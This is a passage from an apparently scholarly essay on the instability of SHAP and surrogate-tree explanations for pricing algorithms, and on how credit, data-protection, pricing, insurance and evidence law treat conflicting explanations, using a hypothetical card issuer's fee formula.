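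Three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of variables can match every version of a model, stay the same across versions and also order every pair of variables. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The proof assumes only that some versions rank two variables in opposite orders. For example, savings ranks above late payments under 100 + 20·S and below them under 100 + 20·L, so any fixed order of the two is wrong about one version.

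They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Their theory is less successful at predicting the size of the effect. For boosted trees and two variables with a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the variable the program picks first will get about 5.3 times as many splits as the other, but the measured ratio was 1.3 with trees of three layers.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which produces a tie when two variables are interchangeable. For the card issuer, a tie between savings and late payments would describe the training process well but any one year's prices poorly. A customer with low savings and a clean record pays $120 in one year and $100 in another, and a tie explains neither fee. Reporting a tie is, however, consistent with the view that a report should include all near-equal explanations.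 Caraker and colleagues also warn that the result of a SHAP audit for proxies can depend on the random seed. In this example, the audits would differ because the algorithms differ, and both could be right, so the regulator should test each version that the issuer deploys.

Some sources of randomness change explanations more than others. Apicella and colleagues also used four attribution methods to compare explanations in their pools of 100 neural networks, wherever two networks chose the same class. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top-ranked inputs. Changing the order of the data, or which units were randomly switched off during training, had less effect. The differences were smaller for images. These networks classified spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waves, so the results may not carry over to customer files. The researchers'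 advice still applies: a firm should record each source of randomness separately, and anyone who averages explanations should report how much they vary.

Rankings can also be very stable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), models retrained on elite football data with different seeds produced nearly the same SHAP rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. Caraker and colleagues expect random forests to share credit evenly between correlated variables, because the trees grow independently. If a seller's algorithm is similarly stable, a reviewer who uses a large enough pseudo-sample may get a list that stays valid for several versions. This is the situation the sampling-noise view describes best.

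### Evidence from different kinds of model

A seller also chooses what kind of model to train. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared four tree-based models with a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five gave the same label. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation of the SHAP scores was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. On census data about income, the regression's top variables consistently included sex, while those of one tree-based model were marital status, relationship and occupation. A reviewer who checked the top variables for sex would question only the regression, even though both models gave the same labels in these cases.

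These results probably exaggerate how much explanations of prices would disagree. Two models that put someone's risk at 51% and 95% give the same label, but a lender pricing by risk would charge very different amounts. The study also used one version of SHAP for the tree-based models and another for the regression. When LIME was used for both kinds of model, on five of the datasets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The study's author thinks this is because LIME's linear approximations make different models look alike, but using the same method for both may also have narrowed the gap.

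In another of the study's experiments, pairs of models built with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, had identical rankings when only the random seed changed. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so each pair was probably the same model trained twice, and the result is weak evidence that seeds make no difference. In a separate comparison, 34.4% of pairs of neural networks had rank correlations below 0.5, compared with 10.0% of pairs of tree-based models.

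Despite these reservations, the study is a reason to include several kinds of model in a near-equal set, and it strengthens the case against letting sellers explain their own pricing.

Knowing the true formula behind the data doesn't tell you what a particular model does. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes a simulation of 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, in which several models with low error gave different SHAP rankings. Nobody could have told from the data alone which ranking matched the formula. That is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn what determines credit scores. A regulator has an easier task, because she wants to know what the issuer's own model does and can query it.

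### What an experiment on real prices could settle

Nearly all of this evidence comes from changes in explanations, which can change more than the model does. In cases where SHAP gave two models of house prices different top variables, Spieker and colleagues found no matching difference in sensitivity 76% of the time. Some of the disagreement other researchers found between retrained models may therefore come from SHAP. None of these studies examined prices that a seller charged.

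A regulator with a seller's algorithm and records could learn much more. She would retrain the algorithm 100 times, some with new random seeds, some with a fresh sample of past customers and some as a different kind of model, and discard any version that earned noticeably less. She would have each remaining version price the same 10,000 real customers with and without an edit to the savings entry in their files. She would also run a transparency protocol and SHAP on each version. If all 100 remained, she could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of versions that charge more for low savings. She could then use the seller's archive of past versions to check whether its real updates vary as much as her retrained versions.

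If the edits had nearly the same effect in every version while the lists of key variables kept changing, the problem would be with the lists. A larger pseudo-sample or a better-defined question might fix them, and testing the algorithm directly would avoid the problem. If the savings surcharge ranged from nothing to $20 across versions while most customers' fees stayed put, even a perfect list would be out of date at the next retraining. The regulator would then have to report the whole range, review every new version, or require a fixed and readable rule. If individual customers' fees changed a great deal from one version to the next, what a customer paid would depend partly on a random seed, and no list of variables would describe that problem.

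## What the law asks an explanation to establish

Conflicts between lists of key variables matter in law only if a rule makes an outcome depend on the list. A rule could require the one correct list of what drives a price, a true statement that several different lists might satisfy, or merely something useful to the recipient. Most American and European rules that bear on pricing algorithms require a true statement about what the algorithm did, and none of the main ones requires a unique list.

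### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, the American rule on explaining credit refusals, comes closest to requiring a particular list of reasons. The lender must give accurate reasons and can't omit any principal reason. But the official interpretation accepts more than one comparison group for identifying those reasons, so two lenders with identical algorithms could lawfully send different lists.

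Suppose an issuer starts every applicant at 100 points, takes off 10 for low savings and 10 for a late payment, and refuses anyone below 85. An applicant with both scores 80 and is refused. A refusal letter that mentions only the late payment would be true but incomplete, because savings counted just as much and the issuer has to name both. If the issuer instead took off 20 points for low savings and ignored late payments, the same letter would be false, even though a decision tree based only on late payments would still account for 64% of the variance in the scores.

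The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, used to give lenders more specific advice. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. It added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form when the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website.

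The withdrawal didn't remove the lenders' duty, because the circulars only interpreted the regulation. But applicants can no longer point to a current official warning about approximations, so lenders are freer to argue that a tree with 90% fidelity is accurate enough. That argument should fail for the scores in this example, because a tree with one question has to omit one of two factors that the issuer scored equally.

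Regulation B also rarely requires an issuer to explain a price. An issuer that offers a customer the card at $120 hasn't refused her, and if she accepts, she generally has no right under the regulation to a statement of reasons.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that information has to contain. The case arose because a company's explanation seemed to contradict its own assessment.

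A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When CK asked how the company had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought Dun & Bradstreet should hand over its formula, the personal data it had used, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's answer.

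The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. It might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the refusal was based on an assessment that differed from the result CK received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it reached that assessment.

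The GDPR therefore calls for a statement that is both true and useful. If the card fee were 100 + 20·S, the issuer couldn't use the tree on late payments to explain a customer's fee, because it never applied that rule to her. If the fee were 100 + 10·S + 10·L, the issuer could truthfully tell a customer with both characteristics either that her fee would have been $10 lower with a clean record or that it would have been $10 lower with normal savings. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk points out that one decision can have several such explanations, and that whoever chooses among them gains power over the person who receives them. Pamuk writes about government, but an issuer that mentioned only the late payment would also steer its customer away from the savings surcharge, which she has most reason to contest.

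The judgment gives her some protection because the explanation must also let her understand which of her personal data the company used, so the issuer should mention savings too. But no company can concisely explain the effect of each of 300 entries in a customer file. It will have to choose which ones to explain, and national courts will have to decide how much explanation is enough.

An issuer can't avoid the duty to explain by calling its formula a trade secret. It would have to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the secret against the customer's rights. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that Austria may not apply a rule that generally denies access in such cases. This procedure suits cases where two explanations disagree, because a judge who can see the formula doesn't have to choose between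 two decision trees that imitate it.

It is less certain whether the right covers prices at all. The operator refused outright to give CK a contract worth only €10 a month, but a fee that is $10 higher may not affect a customer significantly enough for the right to apply. The law may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in the summer of 2026.

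Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, people who suffer a significant adverse effect from that decision may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance, but not retail pricing in general. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR will often apply instead.

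The start date of Article 86 is unclear. The Act's general start date is 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of the Act, but the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 as one of them. The right therefore seems to have applied since August. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system and owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that the article refers to a list that already exists. Two guides to the new timetable, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), don't discuss the point.

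"Main elements" is a looser standard than "principal reasons", and the Act doesn't prescribe a method for ranking the elements. If savings and late payments contributed equally to a refusal, the lender is again safest naming both.

### Telling customers that a price is personal

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." This notice lists no variables, so a dispute over variables would not affect it. A shop that priced with the card issuer's formula would display the same words whichever tree its lawyers used to explain the formula. Mass Market Retailers' *Court dismisses NRF challenge to algorithmic pricing disclosure* reports that the Act also bans uses of data about protected characteristics, such as race and sex, that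 lead to discriminatory treatment. To enforce that ban, the state would need to know what the algorithm does with the data.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the disclosure on free speech grounds, arguing that it forces shops to mislead their customers. Stempel reported for Reuters in October 2025 that a federal judge in Manhattan had dismissed the suit. The federation appealed, and the New York Attorney General filed the *Brief for Appellee* in the federal appeals court in February 2026.

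Other states have gone beyond disclosure. Maryland's governor signed the Protection From Predatory Pricing Act on 28 April 2026, effective 1 October. Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026) explains that the Act bars certain food retailers and delivery services from using dynamic pricing or personal data to charge a particular consumer more. States Newsroom's *States begin banning 'surveillance pricing' that uses personal data to charge more* (2026) listed Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey as the three states that had enacted restrictions by August of that year. Colorado was not listed, although its legislature had passed a measure by May.

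Under a law like Maryland's, the two trees should lead to the same result. Savings and payment history are both personal data, so a grocer that raised someone's price because of either would have broken the law. The conflict would matter only if one tree used personal data and the other used something impersonal, such as the shop's remaining stock. A court would then need to know which the algorithm used.

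### What insurance reviewers ask

Insurance regulators can examine a pricing model before customers pay its prices. In much of the United States, insurers must file their rates with the state, and state laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Unfair discrimination here usually means charging people differently without a matching difference in expected cost. Reviewers ask insurers which variables matter most in a model and use the answers to decide what to examine more closely.

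A ranking only has to help the reviewer decide which surcharges to question. A surcharge doesn't become lawful because its variable ranks tenth instead of third. If the insurer's ranking puts late payments first and the reviewer's puts savings first, she can ask the insurer to justify both surcharges with claims data. The card issuer's surcharge for low savings reflects no difference in cost, so it would fail that test under either ranking.

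The choice of ranking could still change the result if the reviewer examined only the top few variables and savings ranked just below them. She can guard against this by asking for every variable the model uses and how much each can change a premium.

### The two trees in court

Suppose a consumer protection agency brings a case against the card issuer over its fee of 100 + 10·S + 10·L. The agency's expert uses the tree on savings to argue that the issuer charges people for their present bias. The issuer's expert uses the tree on late payments to argue that the issuer prices for risk. Both trees have 90% fidelity, and both experts ran their tests honestly on the same million artificial customers.

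Neither tree proves that the algorithm uses the variable the tree splits on, because that variable may only be correlated with one the algorithm does use. But the issuer's tree gives the agency evidence that something besides late payments affects the fee. If late payments alone determined the fee, a tree that splits on them would reproduce every fee exactly, and this one leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. The agency can find the other factor by looking at customers with clean payment records. Those with low savings pay $110 and the rest pay $100, although the issuer's tree predicts $101 for all of them.

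Most real algorithms would be harder to diagnose. A tree also loses fidelity when it sorts a variable such as income into a few bands, and any of several hundred entries could account for what the tree leaves unexplained. The agency would do better to get a copy of the algorithm and test the savings entry directly.

Whether the issuer knew about the surcharge depends on what its staff had seen. If they ran a protocol once and got the tree on late payments, they learned that late payments predict the fees well, but not that the issuer charges for savings. The issuer can then still plead ignorance, an excuse that Bar-Gill and his co-authors hoped transparency protocols would remove. If staff ran the protocol ten times, saw savings in five of the trees and filed one of the other five, the issuer is in a much weaker position. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court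 held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Discarding the five trees that included savings and never testing the savings entry could come close to that. A regulator who wants to prove knowledge should therefore require sellers to keep the results of every run.

The agency can also give the issuer knowledge by sending it the results of a direct test on the savings entry. The issuer can't claim ignorance about fees it charges after that.

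Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Neither tree shows it, because neither savings nor payment history is protected. Even a tree that used sex wouldn't be enough, because sex could also be a stand-in for another variable. The agency would have to show that the fee changes when only the entry for sex changes, or that the issuer chose to charge for savings because more women would pay. Evidence of that choice would come from emails and design documents, not from a model of the prices. To challenge the issuer for exploiting present bias, the agency would need a different law, such as a ban on unfair or abusive practices.

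The safe harbour that Bar-Gill and his co-authors discuss is only a proposal, so its effect would depend on how a legislature worded it. If it required only a list with no suspicious characteristics, the tree based on late payments would protect the issuer. If it required that no near-equal tree contain a suspicious characteristic, the issuer would lose its protection, but so would some innocent issuers. A better condition would require that the fee stay the same when the savings entry is changed for each customer in a large random sample. An issuer that charges $10 for low savings would fail this test, while one that charges only for late payments would pass, whatever characteristics its tree contained.

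### Who has to prove what

When two trees tie, the side with the burden of proof loses if its own tree is its only evidence. This applies whether the agency has to prove that the issuer charges for savings or the issuer has to prove that it doesn't.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered conflicting accounts of how a risk score used a defendant's sex. A judge had seen Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, before sentencing him. Loomis argued that the program treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the program used sex only to compare him with the right statistical group. Loomis couldn't check because the program's owner kept its workings secret. The court held that he had to show that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing him, and that he hadn't shown this. It also thought that using sex made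 the scores more accurate.

*Loomis* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both involved conflicting accounts of a score, but neither is exactly like the dispute over the card fee. Loomis and the state disagreed about the program's design, and neither relied on a model fitted to the program's outputs. In the Austrian case, one company's account conflicted with its own result. In both cases, the person who received the score was also much less able to find out the truth than the company that produced it.

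American employment law divides the work between the parties in a way that would suit the card fee better. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a worker first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for its action, and the worker has to prove that this reason is a pretext. In a pricing case, the agency's tree could serve as the first step, because a well-fitting tree that includes a suspicious characteristic is a fair reason to demand an answer. The issuer's tree shouldn't count as an adequate answer, since the issuer has the algorithm and can easily provide better evidence. It could price a few thousand customers twice, with and without the change to their savings entries, and hand over the results and a copy of the algorithm.

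The agency would still have to persuade the court. But if the issuer refused to run the test, or had deleted the version that set the disputed fees, the court could reasonably infer that the result would have hurt the issuer's case. The issuer should carry the whole burden when it claims a safe harbour, because it is asking for protection that other sellers don't have.

### Would a court accept a tree as evidence?

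In an American federal court, the judge decides whether an expert may testify. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not comes from a reliable method, reliably applied to enough facts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether the method is testable, how often it produces errors, and whether other specialists accept it.

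Fitting a tree to a pricing algorithm does well on most of these. Other experts can repeat the procedure, and Hooker's tests can show whether a rerun would probably produce the same tree. The error rate is harder to judge because it depends on what the expert claims. The 90% fidelity is a good measure if the expert claims that the tree reproduces the fees. But if the expert claims that the issuer charges for savings, the court needs to know how often the method names a variable that the algorithm doesn't use, which fidelity doesn't measure.

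Researchers could measure that rate by running the protocol on algorithms whose formulas they know. Suppose they found that it flags savings for 80% of issuers that add a surcharge for low savings and for 30% of those that don't, where savings stands in for something else. If one issuer in five has the surcharge, then out of 100 issuers the protocol would flag savings for 16 that have it and 24 that don't. A tree that uses savings would therefore raise the probability of a surcharge from 20% to 40%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to meet the "more likely than not" standard in most American civil cases.

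In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. An expert who moves from "savings predicts the fee" to "the issuer charges for savings" leaves such a gap, which a direct test can close. A judge could reasonably let both experts present their trees as descriptions of the fees but forbid them to testify from a tree alone about what the algorithm uses. Agencies often follow looser rules of evidence in their hearings, so the argument there would be about how much weight each tree deserves.

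### A right to query the system

Changing a single entry on an application can produce evidence of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law against job discrimination, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of using software that automatically rejected older applicants. One rejected applicant had reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the evidence.

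*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes making this kind of test a right, called counterfactual interrogation. Someone who receives an adverse decision from an algorithm would have 30 days to request access to a test version, where they could submit up to 50 altered copies of their own file and see how the score changes. They would choose which entries to vary, a choice the company makes when it selects its own counterfactual explanation. The company would have to run the version that made the decision and keep its logs for three years, but it wouldn't have to reveal the model's internal workings.

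Stewart suggests four results that would give someone grounds to appeal:

- the change turns a refusal into an acceptance, or the reverse
- it moves the person by more than 15 percentile points
- it moves someone close to the pass mark by more than 5 points
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination

In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This increase would create a presumption in her favour, and the employer would have to give a legitimate reason for the difference, but it wouldn't automatically reverse the decision.

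Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. The table covers the 120 cases that had ended. Any settlement of at least $50,000 counts as a success.

| Claimants' access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

All six claims that failed despite full access to evidence were against online platforms, which American law shields from much liability for what their users post. The quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference. Among claimants with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none. The four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no access all lost.

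These figures don't show that access helps claimants win. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, and that judges may grant access more readily when a case looks strong. He also classified all the cases himself. In borderline cases, he counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is more likely when the case is strong. His main categories cover access, outcome, quality of explanation and legal resources, but not whether the two sides offered rival explanations, so the survey can't show how often courts face a dispute like the one over the two trees.

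A card customer with low savings and a late payment could make good use of such a right. Of all customers, 45% pay $100, 10% pay $110 and 45% pay $120. If she changed her savings entry to normal, her fee would fall from $120 to $110. With each group placed at its midpoint, she would move from about the 78th percentile to the 50th, well over Stewart's threshold of 15 points. But changing her payment record would have the same effect, and the issuer is entitled to charge for late payments. Stewart would have regulators define the kinds of change that shouldn't affect a legitimate assessment, such as a different way of writing a name. Someone would therefore have to decide in advance that savings belongs on that list, or the issuer would have to show that its surcharge matches a difference in cost.

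A company could also cheat by recognising the test version's standard queries and suppressing any suspicious differences. Stewart proposes that agencies run unannounced tests with unusual changes and punish companies that treat test queries differently from real ones, as regulators do with carmakers that cheat on emissions tests.

The limit of 50 queries, meant to stop people from mapping the whole model, also restricts what a customer can test. Stewart expects a standard set of 10 to 15 queries to cover the usual protected characteristics, which leaves at least 35 for anything else the customer suspects. A customer whose file has 300 entries could test only about one in eight of them, even if it made sense to change each one on its own. She would need some idea of where to start, and either the agency's tree or the issuer's would give her one.
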